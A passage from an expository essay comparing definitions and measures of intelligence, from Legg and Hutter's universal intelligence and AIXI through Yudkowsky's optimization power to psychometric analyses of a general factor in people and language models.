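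The measure gives a low score to an agent that specializes in one complicated task. If the rules of chess took only 100 bits to describe, chess would have a weight of less than one in a million trillion trillion, so the chess computer Deep Blue would score almost nothing for playing it well. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple learner that records which actions have led to reward after which observations and usually picks the best one. This ranking seems right if the aim is to measure general ability, since the learner picks up simple patterns in almost any environment and Deep Blue can only play chess.

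Legg and Hutter go on to improve the trivial learner step by step. It fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing something different from last time, because it doesn't remember its last action. A version with a slightly longer memory succeeds. Both versions fail on a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down on the next move gives a much larger one. An agent that looks two rewards ahead climbs the slide. They argue that each improvement generally raises universal intelligence, so one scale covers everything from random behaviour to very capable agents.

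### AIXI, the top of the scale

The scale also has a theoretical maximum, reached by AIXI, an idealized agent Hutter had described earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible and gives simpler ones a higher probability, using the same weights 2^(−K). After each observation and reward, it updates those probabilities, considers every possible action and future, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter also proved that AIXI's performance approaches the best possible in any environment where a general agent could achieve this.

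Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general, and even if one could, working through every possible future would be infeasible. But AIXI gives the scale a maximum that doesn't depend on how intelligent humans are. AIXI scores highest by design, so its top score isn't independent evidence that the formula measures intelligence. Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an earlier ranking that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations.

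### From a definition to a test

Because of the same problem with K, nobody can calculate any agent's universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition needn't be a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence, roughly, as one with no pattern that would let us compress it. We can't check a sequence for every possible pattern, so we check for many and accept that we may have missed one. If we defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. The comparison is a good answer to Boring's "Intelligence is what the tests test", because a developer can likewise build a program that does well on a known IQ test and is useless at everything else.

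Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test that approximates the definition. They generated programs at random in a language with eight basic symbols and used each program as an environment, rather than looking for the shortest description of each environment. The chance of generating any particular program halves with each extra bit, so simple programs turn up more often and the weights don't have to be applied separately. The agent's score, called its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, is its average reward. They ran each program twice, swapping gains and losses the second time, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They discarded programs that ran too long.

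Legg and Veness tested six agents. One acted at random, and one tracked the average reward for each action but ignored what it observed. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method of estimating the future reward from each action in each situation. The last was MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI. After 100,000 moves per environment, the scores rose in that order, as they had expected. In shorter runs the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more planning effort per move consistently raised its score, and small changes to the set-up made little difference to the results.

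So the definition can lead to a working test, which was in doubt. The results are much weaker evidence that the test measures intelligence, because the ranking was "sensible" only in that it matched what the researchers already thought of the agents. Five of the six agents were designed to learn from rewards, which is what the test requires.

People might not do well on such a test. Legg and Veness describe a related experiment in which other researchers used small environments with random patterns, and people did no better than simple Q-learning. They suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people would beat some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialized for information from human senses. Anyone who wants a measure without a human standard has to accept that people could get a low score. But if a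 full test ranked an ordinary adult below simple Q-learning, most of us would conclude that it was measuring something other than intelligence.

### Computing cost

An agent's universal intelligence doesn't depend on how much computing it does. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. The formula would give full credit to a similar table that covered enough environments, and Legg and Hutter say they don't care how such a machine works if it can solve a huge range of problems. Minsky said that corals don't count as intelligent because evolution did the work for them. The formula has no such condition, so the table would get full credit even if somebody else had worked out all the answers.

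They argue that adding a limit on resources to the definition would be superfluous if every real agent has limited resources anyway. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, the limit would be wrong, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

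The rat example is persuasive, but the claim that a limit would be superfluous is less so, because the formula's environments wait for the agent's next move. A program that takes a century to compute each action gets the same score as one that takes the same actions immediately. Real environments don't wait, so a driver who needs an hour to work out the perfect response to a skid will find it too late. The formula does reward an agent for learning from few moves, which Legg and Hutter call being "data efficient", but it doesn't reward using less computation.

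### Systems that aren't after a reward

A measure based on rewards seems to leave out systems that don't pursue any. The engineer Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, points out that every intelligence we had known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped our intuitions about intelligence. One such intuition may be that intelligence always serves some want. But a language model that translates a contract accurately and then stops has done something that takes intelligence, whether or not it wanted anything.

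Legg and Hutter allowed that an agent without goals might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they thought its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That isn't true of the language model, because anyone can observe the translation, and the client will pay for it.

A better reply, using their framework, is to treat the prompt as an observation, the answer as an action and an examiner's mark as the reward. The goal then belongs to the examiner, and the model can earn marks without wanting them, so the formula can give it a score. That score could still be unfairly low, because most of the environments in the sum contain no instructions and the agent has to work out the task from its rewards. Legg and Hutter acknowledge, in discussing animals, that reward-based tests don't separate solving a task from learning what the task is. A model that is excellent when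 told what to do, but passive otherwise, would look much less capable than it is. The objection therefore still applies to how the formula ranks such a model, even if the formula can score it. The formula doesn't settle whether capable systems come to have goals of their own.

### Who decides what has a goal?

McCarthy's definition, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", also relies on goals. In *The Definition of Intelligence*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2016) considers it one of the best definitions, partly because it allows for different degrees and kinds of intelligence. But he asks how we can tell that a system has a goal. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he answers that a goal lies in the relationship between the system and an observer, not in the system alone. A system has a goal for a given observer if it is "more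 usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms".

A homeowner does best to think of her thermostat as trying to keep the house at a steady temperature. A repairman has to think about how its parts work, so for him it has no goal. Similarly, a weak chess player can best understand a chess program as trying to checkmate him, while its programmer may predict it better, and beat it, by thinking about the code.

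If Sutton is right, two people could disagree about whether a thermostat has any intelligence in McCarthy's sense without either being mistaken. Legg and Hutter's formula largely avoids this problem, which would otherwise seem to threaten their claim that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria". The formula specifies the rewards in every environment and measures how much the thermostat would collect, so the homeowner and the repairman would get the same answer whatever goal they think the thermostat has.

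Applying the formula to a real system still depends on an observer's choices. With a thermostat, for example, somebody has to decide which signals count as observations and which count as reward. Legg and Hutter say that reward is strictly "an interpretation of the state of the environment", and that they include it in the environment for convenience. Their measure is objective in roughly the way that speed is. The speed of a cup on a moving train depends on whether it is measured against the train or the platform, but everybody who uses the same reference point agrees on the speed.

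Sutton's test depends on what the observer knows. The better we understand a system's mechanism, the less we need to mention its goals, so a machine could stop counting as intelligent for us merely because we had studied it. Minsky accepted a similar consequence when he compared intelligence to the unexplored regions of Africa.

Observers may be able to agree on more than this suggests. In a 2001 note, *Mind is About Information*, Sutton used an example from the psychologist William James. An air bubble rising through water stays trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog keeps trying different routes until it gets around the jar. Anyone can see that the frog is trying different ways to reach the same goal, regardless of what they know about frogs. Sutton's chess example also assumes that the program doesn't look very far ahead. If it searches deeply enough, even its programmer can't follow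 the calculation and has to predict its moves by asking what would help it win.

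## The case for defining intelligence as efficient search or adaptation

Legg and Hutter's formula does not lower the score of a driver who needs an hour to work out the perfect response to a skid. Another group of researchers thinks the time taken matters as much as the response. They define intelligence by how well a process finds good outcomes given the resources it uses to find them, and they apply the definition equally to brains, computers and patches of living tissue.

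### Optimization power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure the first half of this, how good the outcome is. In *Optimization* (2008), he starts with all the outcomes that could have happened and ranks them by how much the process prefers them. He then finds the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

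Suppose a robot can pack a van in 1,024 ways, ranked by how little space they waste. If it finds the single best packing, the share of packings at least as good as its choice is 1/1,024, and its optimization power is 10 bits. If three other packings are as good or better, the share is 4/1,024 and its optimization power is 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the share, so 20 bits corresponds to about one outcome in a million. When outcomes can't be counted, as with temperatures, we need a rule for what share of the possibilities each range makes up.

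This definition is attractive because its formula doesn't refer to people. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane around a "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon, and he thinks IQ would be just as parochial a guide for building machines. His measure also lets us compare systems with different goals, because it uses the share of possible outcomes that a system ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. That share stays the same if we multiply all the system's values by five, and so do the system's choices. We can't simply compare the average value of each system's results, because the multiplication would change that average.

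A reader named Toby objected with two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, all the bits must be the same. In the second, they must form a nice song in MP3 format. Only two strings solve the first task, so solving it takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. Many more strings make a nice song, so the second task scores lower, even though writing a song is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can solve.

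Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems trivial only because our minds invent the short program without apparent effort. Somebody who could only submit random strings and hear "yes" or "no" would find the first task harder. This is true, but it means optimization power measures how rare an outcome is rather than how hard it was to reach.

### Counting the cost

A program that tries every possible packing always finds the best one and gets all 10 bits. One commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that exhaustive search is usually the "best" method if nobody counts the time or the number of attempts. The economist Robin Hanson made a related point about Yudkowsky's fuller account, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), noting that wealth and power also let people reach otherwise unlikely goals.

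Yudkowsky therefore defined intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Muehlhauser (2012) adopted this definition because, if two agents are equally good at getting what they want but one needs much less computing time, that one seems more intelligent.

Taken literally, the division gives misleading scores. A program that makes one random guess in a large space and stops gets about 1.4 bits on average, because some guesses are lucky. A program that makes 1,024 random guesses and keeps the best gets about 11 bits, or roughly a hundredth of a bit per attempt. Neither program does anything clever, but the first scores over a hundred times higher.

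Yudkowsky himself gave a similar example. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations, but the second mind is probably much better designed, since it hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the work. When Hanson pressed him, Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

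Hanson wanted to use a production function, which economists use to describe how a system's output depends on its inputs. Yudkowsky doubted that it would help, because economists value inputs and outputs by their market prices, and somebody has to do the valuing that sets those prices.

The partial ordering is less informative than a ratio, but it is usable. An examiner can run two programs on the same computer for an hour each and see which finds the better packing. A commenter in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) argued that Yudkowsky's measure already includes resource use implicitly. In a test like this it does, because a program that uses its hour poorly finds a worse packing. The ordering can't rank a slow program that finds an excellent packing against a fast program that finds only a fair packing.

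Yudkowsky's full definition is "efficient cross-domain optimization". He added "cross-domain" because a bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, like the bee, is limited to one domain. But the formula for bits doesn't include breadth, and Toby asked which set of problems Yudkowsky had in mind, since it could hardly be all of them.

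### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, start from the cost instead of adding it afterwards. They want a measure of biological intelligence that covers everything from single cells to complex organisms, including those without brains. They compare what an organism spends on solving a problem with what a random walk would spend:

search efficiency = log₁₀ (cost of blind search ÷ cost of the organism's search)

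If blind search would take a million trials and the organism takes 100, the ratio is 10,000 and the score is 4. Each extra point means the organism needs a tenth as many trials. The two random guessers are no longer a problem, because they do no better than blind search and so score zero however long they keep going.

The score depends heavily on the problem, though, and can rise without the cell becoming any cleverer. Suppose a cell sits at the closed end of a narrow channel with food 100 steps away. A cell that moves back and forth at random takes 10,000 steps on average to get there, and one that follows the scent takes 100, so the scent-following cell scores 2. If the food is 1,000 steps away, the random cell needs a million steps on average and the scent-following cell needs 1,000, so it scores 3.

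The baseline matters even more when the search isn't through ordinary space. Suppose that a flatworm, which can normally regrow a lost head, is in a harmful chemical and can regrow one only by changing the activity of five particular genes. If we assume it had to find those five among 1,000 candidates, there are about 8 trillion combinations to search. If we assume 20,000 candidates, there are over 3 million times as many combinations, and the worm's score rises by more than six points even though only our assumption has changed.

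All such measures need this kind of baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several, includes a "default distribution" in its general set-up, the outcomes we would expect if the system did nothing or took some default action.

But the choice of baseline matters less than these examples suggest when two systems face the same problem. If blind search costs B and the two systems spend a and b, the difference between their scores is

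log₁₀(B ÷ a) − log₁₀(B ÷ b) = log₁₀(b ÷ a)

and B has disappeared. Yudkowsky's bits have a similar property. Changing how we measure the space can change how many bits two outcomes get, but it can't put the worse outcome ahead, because everything at least as good as the better outcome is also at least as good as the worse one. So both measures can rank systems on a shared problem without much argument about the baseline. They are far less reliable for comparing a flatworm with a chess program, which was a large part of the reason for wanting a measure that didn't depend on what the system was.

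### Thermostats and coins

Somebody also has to supply the ranking of outcomes. Yudkowsky would infer it from behaviour, but Hanson objected that we could explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some preference. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, we could suppose that a powerful mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits of optimization.

Yudkowsky answers by asking whether talking about preferences shortens the description of what happens. Saying that a mind wanted that sequence of coin flips takes about 30 bits, the same as listing the flips, so we gain nothing by supposing there was a mind. "Deep Blue wants to win" is short and correctly predicts how many games will end. This test handles the random coin well and stops a critic from inventing a goal after the event.

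A thermostat is harder to exclude because it repeatedly achieves a simple goal. Suppose a room would otherwise be equally likely to be at any temperature from 0 to 40 degrees, and the thermostat keeps it within half a degree of 20. That is a one-degree range out of 40, or 5.3 bits. If the temperature would otherwise have varied independently from hour to hour, the thermostat accumulates over 500 bits in 100 hours, far more than needed to pick out one atom in the observable universe.

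Yudkowsky has two possible replies. The first is that if a coin always lands heads, we don't need to say that it wants to, because "it always lands heads" is already a complete description. The second is his view that we should talk about goals only when we can predict where a system will end up but not the steps it will take. We can predict a thermostat's steps, since it turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. But this test for goals, like Sutton's, depends on what the observer knows, and Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful enough mind might be able to predict even people without mentioning goals.

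The better reply is that intelligence requires breadth. A thermostat can only switch the heating, no matter who is observing it, so it has some optimization power but almost no intelligence. This reply depends mostly on "cross-domain", the part of the definition that Yudkowsky defined least precisely.

### Is evolution intelligent?

Evolution passes the test of breadth, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. It also has enormous optimization power, since it produced rabbits even though hardly any arrangement of a rabbit's atoms would make a living one. Yudkowsky still calls it stupid because it needs so much time and so many trials. He thinks human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make products far superior to anything in biology. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), he adds that people can design one part in anticipation of another, change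 several interlocking parts at once, and learn from a single test.

Under Chis-Ciure and Levin's formula, which compares a search method with chance, a mindless imitation of evolution can score nearly as high as a careful person. Suppose the task is to guess a hidden string of 100 bits, and each guess reveals how many bits are right. Blind guessing takes about 10³⁰ attempts. A crude imitation of evolution, which flips one bit at random and keeps the change if the count goes up, needs about 450 attempts and scores roughly 27. A careful person who tests the bits in order needs about 100 attempts and scores 28.

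So evolution looks highly intelligent compared with chance and much less so compared with engineers. Yudkowsky measures power against chance, but he brings in people when he turns to efficiency. He says the definition has to take resources into account because "we don't want natural selection to look as 'intelligent' as humans". That is reasonable if the aim is to stay close to how people use the word, but it means the efficiency condition is there partly to rank humans above natural selection.

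One could also accept that evolution is somewhat intelligent. This would be an odd use of the word, though less odd than it sounds if intelligence comes in degrees. But a scale on which a process that can't plan scores 27 and a person scores 28 would be hard to accept.

### Adapting with too little knowledge

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has insufficient knowledge when it has to act without knowing everything the task depends on, and insufficient resources when it lacks the time or memory to consider everything it does know. An emergency room doctor is short of both, because she has to treat the patient before all the test results come back and doesn't have time to consider every disease she has read about.

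Wang's definition excludes sorting programs, as intended. Such a program receives the whole list, follows a procedure that is certain to work, and runs until it has finished. Sorting one list doesn't change how it sorts the next. The definition also seems to exclude AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, because AIXI has unlimited computing power and never has to decide what to leave out.

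Legg and Hutter think limits keep real agents from being as intelligent as they could be, but Wang thinks a system without limits has no need of intelligence, just as someone with unlimited money has no need to budget. Wang's position fits human thinking better, since habits such as guessing from a few cases make sense only for someone who can't check them all, but Legg and Hutter's is easier to turn into a number. Wang agrees that a definition should help us determine how intelligent a system is, but his phrase alone doesn't tell us how to compare two systems that both adapt.

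A natural objection is that success should count for more. Suppose an apprentice changes his technique after every mistake but never makes a chair that stands up, while a master who stopped learning years ago makes excellent chairs. If adaptation is all that matters, the apprentice is the intelligent one. Wang could reply that the master's skill is the result of earlier adaptation, and that an apprentice who never improves isn't adapting. The second reply is convincing, but it makes success part of the definition again, because we can't tell whether a change is an improvement without some idea of what a good chair is.

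Evolution may also fit Wang's wording. Species adapt without knowing how the climate will change, and they have limited numbers and time. A thermostat doesn't fit, because it responds to every cold morning the same way.

### Doing without goals

All these definitions need some standard of good and bad outcomes. Three recent proposals are meant to avoid giving the system a goal, and are based instead on what the system can produce, copy or predict.

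Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, measures how many different things a system can do for its size:

intelligence density = log N ÷ C

N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length in bits of the system's full description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't shorten the description of the other. A rock scores zero because it has essentially one output. A simple logic gate has two possible outputs and takes about 4 bits to describe, so it scores log₂ 2 ÷ 4 = 0.25.

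The formula gives a score near zero to Block's lookup table, to which Legg and Hutter would give full credit. Choi imagines a table with a reply to every possible 100-word conversation from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and takes about 10⁴⁰³ bits to store, so its density is around 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A short multiplication program can handle longer and longer numbers without growing, so its density increases without limit. Choi calls this "knowing" a domain, as opposed to memorizing it.

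Density alone can produce odd rankings. A language model that takes up a trillion bits and gives answers of up to 1,000 words would have a density of only about 0.00000001, even if every possible string of words counted as an independent output. That is many millions of times lower than the logic gate's. Choi replies that the test is how density changes as the domain grows. Because the gate's domain never grows, it does not count as knowing anything under that test.

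But a program that repeats whatever we type appears to pass the test. The program is tiny and fixed, it can repeat any number of independent things, and every output is correct if the task is to copy. Yet it is no more intelligent than McCarthy's computer that repeats back digits. Choi could reply that the program is intelligent only at copying, because he measures intelligence relative to a domain, but then somebody has to decide which domains are worth knowing.

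Choi's test also excludes some things we might want to include. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of up to 64 bits never makes a mistake, but Choi says it doesn't know addition, because a circuit for longer numbers would need more parts. He accepts this result and presents it as a new prediction. His position is consistent, but the test could classify two machines differently even if they gave the same answers to every question we ever asked.

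Ng defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce more examples of it. A judge, either a person or a program, tries to tell the new examples from the originals, and the system is intelligent about that concept to the extent that the judge fails. If people can't tell a program's drawings from genuine frames in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, the program is intelligent about that style. Ng also considers pigeons that learned in 15 to 30 days to sort breast-cancer slides with up to 95% accuracy to be intelligent about those slides, regardless of their other abilities.

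This definition is broad. Ng accepts as intelligent systems that rely on memorization, companies that keep launching products under one brand, and species that reproduce. A photocopier would get a perfect score, since nobody can tell its output from the original. The definition can also penalize doing better than the examples. If a student reads ten mediocre sonnets and writes a superb one, a judge of quality will easily tell it from the others, and the student will score poorly.

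We can avoid the second problem by choosing "sonnets" as the concept instead of "mediocre sonnets", but then the result depends on who chooses. Ng replies that the choice isn't arbitrary, because concepts that serve human needs spread and get studied, and human needs are only one of the environments that could select concepts. That explains which concepts we are likely to choose, but it also means that human needs will usually determine what counts as intelligence in practice.

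Chen compares six kinds of definition, including IQ tests, reward optimization and learning efficiency, and finds that those based on predicting the future explain a lot and are practical to test. We can check a forecast without knowing what the forecaster wants. Prediction also seems to be part of most intelligent behaviour, from catching a ball to planning a harvest.

If prediction were enough, though, a printed tide table would be intelligent, since it accurately forecasts a year of tides. Proving a theorem would not count as intelligent, because it doesn't forecast anything. We would also have to decide which predictions matter. A driver who predicts the path of every raindrop on the windscreen but doesn't see the lorry coming makes far more correct forecasts than one who sees it and brakes. We could exclude the tide table by requiring a system to benefit from its predictions, but we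 would then need a standard for what benefits it, which again requires ranking outcomes.

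## The case for dropping the single word

A definition based on learning leaves out experts who have stopped learning, and one based on results leaves out beginners who learn fast. Some researchers conclude that "intelligence" covers several different properties, and that we should name whichever one we mean.

### Learning and doing

Drexler makes a simple version of this argument in *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*. We call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. A child may learn quickly but have few skills. An adult with anterograde amnesia, which prevents people from forming new lasting memories, may have great expertise but be able to learn little beyond some physical skills. Nobody can say which is more intelligent without first choosing whether to judge learning or doing.

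Most people learn and act at the same time, so using one word for both does little harm. AI developers usually separate the two. They train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Then they freeze the parameters, test the model and run many copies of it to do the work. To improve the model, they collect and filter new data and train another version. Drexler thinks much writing on AI safety overlooks this separation because its authors picture a machine as a person, who inevitably learns while working.

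The separation isn't complete, because a model with fixed parameters can still learn from the text in front of it. This is how GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. The model loses what it learned when the session ends, unless somebody has saved it. That makes it fairly similar to the adult with amnesia, who can also follow a conversation while it lasts.

Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency and Wang's adaptation measure learning. Turing's game, DeepMind's levels of AGI and Yudkowsky's optimization power measure what a system can do, because it scores the same whether it learned a skill or its makers built it in. Hendrycks and colleagues also mostly measure what a system can do, but one of their ten abilities is storing new memories. Ng and Chollet can therefore agree about everything a frozen language model can do and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

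Legg and Hutter's formula combines learning and performance in one score, so an agent that starts well and never improves can get the same score as one that starts badly and learns. We would prefer the learner for a long job and the other agent for a short one.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin's reply to Wang, also favours a mixture. They suggest giving task success a slightly larger role beside adaptation, which would bring the definition closer to how we talk about animals and human experts. They are probably right about how we talk, but combining the two requires deciding how much each counts, which we can avoid by reporting them separately.

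### Tabooing the word

The rationalists, an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking, use a method called tabooing to deal with ambiguous words. It is named after a party game in which a player has to get her partner to say a word such as "baseball" without using related words like "bat" or "hit".

Muehlhauser explains the method in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* with the old puzzle about a tree that falls in a forest where nobody hears it. Albert says it makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. If they stop using the word "sound", they can ask whether the air vibrates and whether anyone has an experience of hearing. They agree on both answers, so they disagreed only about what "sound" means.

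Muehlhauser then asks readers to substitute Yudkowsky's phrase, "efficient cross-domain optimization", wherever he uses the word "intelligence". But the phrase needs tabooing too, since Yudkowsky never settled how to count efficiency or which domains to include. The method works better on a particular claim. Someone who says "AI will soon be more intelligent than us" might mean any of these:

1. By the end of 2028, an AI system will learn an unfamiliar office job from the training materials that new employees get, and after a month will do it as well as the median new employee.
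2. By the end of 2028, an AI system working alone will complete at least half of a published set of projects that each take a skilled professional a month.
3. By the end of 2028, AI systems will make the final decision on more than half of the loans that American banks offer, and no employee will be able to overrule them.

These are claims about learning, doing and power, and any of them could be true while the others were false. A model might complete the projects because it had trained on similar ones, yet fail to learn a new job. Banks could let a crude scoring program make their lending decisions, or regulators could forbid them to use a brilliant one. Each claim also gives a deadline instead of "soon" and specifies the basis for any comparison, so somebody could check it in January 2029.

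A speaker could object that he meant a single ability, not three separate things, and that machines will get better at everything as they gain more of it. Tabooing the word doesn't refute him, but it makes him say what he expects to observe. If he is right, systems that do well on one kind of task should do well on others, and researchers have tested this.

### Power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and replace them with capability and power, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog. By power they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. They think statements about power matter most for predicting AI's effects on society.

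They argue from human history. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years with stone tools and had little control over their surroundings. We have far more control because we inherited tools and knowledge. Krakauer (2026) similarly observes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that writing, mathematics and science all appeared after the human brain had largely stopped evolving. If tools give people power, then AI can too, and how much power AI systems themselves have will depend on what organizations let them control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mostly with people, whose jobs will increasingly consist of working with AI and supervising it.

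Muehlhauser also distinguishes intelligence from power. With ten billion dollars from Bill Gates, he could achieve many more goals, but he doubts anyone would call him more intelligent. His definition divides by resources, which removes the effect of the money. Narayanan and Kapoor care about that effect, because the money changes what a person can do to everyone else.

The argument from history shows that people with similar brains can have very different amounts of power. Brains still matter, since people had to invent the tools, and chimpanzees living in the same forests invented far fewer. A capable system might also gain power that nobody intended to give it, depending partly on whether it had goals of its own. So capability is one cause of power, but the two are still worth measuring separately. A banking regulator, for example, would want to know how many loans a program decides even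 if the program was very simple.

### One scale or many

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to ranking all intelligent systems on one scale. They accept a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, but point out that there are very many possible goals and environments, and that any way of weighting them to produce a single score will be arbitrary.

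Suppose system A scores 90 for mathematics and 40 for vision, while system B scores 60 for both. With equal weights, A scores higher overall, by 65 to 60. If vision counts twice as much as mathematics, B scores higher, by 60 to about 57. Neither weighting is obviously wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that vision and verbal puzzles belong in the same total, although leaving out vision would exclude a large part of most people's thinking.

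They expect AI to combine superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make, which they call strange intelligence. On their view, a silly mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, nor does a high IQ score show that the system has it.

But the weights only affect how two systems rank when each is better at something. If A beat B at both mathematics and vision, A would rank higher under any weighting. More generally, if systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, most reasonable weightings will produce similar rankings. So the more strongly abilities are correlated, the weaker the objection is in practice.

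### The common factor in people

In people, different mental abilities go together fairly closely. Ilić and Gignac (2024) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that scores on a wide range of mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict another, and 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together. The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that the correlations were positive and proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, explained them.

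Psychologists measure the strength of such a factor by the share of variance it explains, meaning how much of the difference between people's scores one weighted total can account for. If *K* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, the best total explains

(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *K*

If ten tests all correlate at 0.45 with one another, the general factor explains (1 + 9 × 0.45) ÷ 10, or about 50%, of the variance in scores. If the correlations were zero, the share would be only 10%. In human samples, the general factor usually explains 40% to 50%.

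Krakauer also cites findings that general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate with one another above 0.95, and that *g* predicts educational attainment and job performance. The factor is therefore not just a product of which questions the test designers chose.

General ability may still not be a single faculty. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. If there were 100 unrelated small abilities, and each test score were the sum of 50 of them chosen at random, two tests would share about 25, and their scores would have a correlation of about 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. That is close to the human figure, even though the example includes no general ability.

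Other psychologists think abilities help one another develop. A child who reads a lot learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Krakauer therefore separates "psychometric *g*", the statistical pattern, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that would cause it. The evidence for the pattern is much stronger than the evidence for the capacity.

### The common factor in language models

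Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in language models. In March 2024 they downloaded test results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variations on one another, so they cut the sample to 591. They assembled 12 tests of common sense, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, well above the human figure.

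They had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, as in theories of human intelligence, but that model didn't fit the data. A model with a general factor and one smaller factor for reading and knowledge fitted acceptably, and the general factor explained 66% of the variance.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, used principal component analysis in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). This method finds the weighted total of scores that explains the most variance, then the total that explains the most of what is left, and so on. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the results look more regular than they are. Krakauer used the same kind of analysis on 19 models with complete results for five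 benchmarks.

| Analysis | Sample | Variance explained by the largest factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| Epoch AI | models with 8 or more scores, benchmarks since 2023 | about half |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because they depend on the number of benchmarks. Five unrelated benchmarks would give 20%, and twelve would give about 8%. The data also end before 2026. But all three analyses found one large factor, so a single score is a reasonable summary for judging which of two language models is generally better.

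### Why the factor may not be one faculty

Language models' test scores could share a common factor even if no single ability produces it, because newer models tend to be better at everything. If we tested children aged 5 to 15 together, spelling would correlate with running speed, since older children are better at both. Epoch AI warns that correlations rise when an analysis includes models released years apart.

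Krakauer tried to remove this effect. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and analysed how far each model's score was above or below the line. The largest factor then explained 77% instead of 90%. Most of the pattern remained, so release date doesn't fully explain it.

He also argues that the factor has weakened as companies have specialized. It explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Each figure comes from only seven models. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, the share fell to 64% among just four later models, which is very weak evidence.

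Krakauer then subtracted the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, which he interprets as a trade-off in which models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When five benchmarks count about equally towards the general score, the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its general level on one benchmark has to be below it on another. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be −1/4, and Krakauer found −0.24. A more informative result is that the two hardest benchmarks, in competition mathematics and graduate-level science, were still positively correlated after the subtraction, as were school arithmetic and programming.

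Size is another common cause. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, with most of the gain among smaller models. Models also learn from much the same text. Countries that win many Olympic medals in swimming also tend to win many in cycling and rowing, and we explain this by their populations and sports budgets without supposing that a country has a general sporting ability.

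Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

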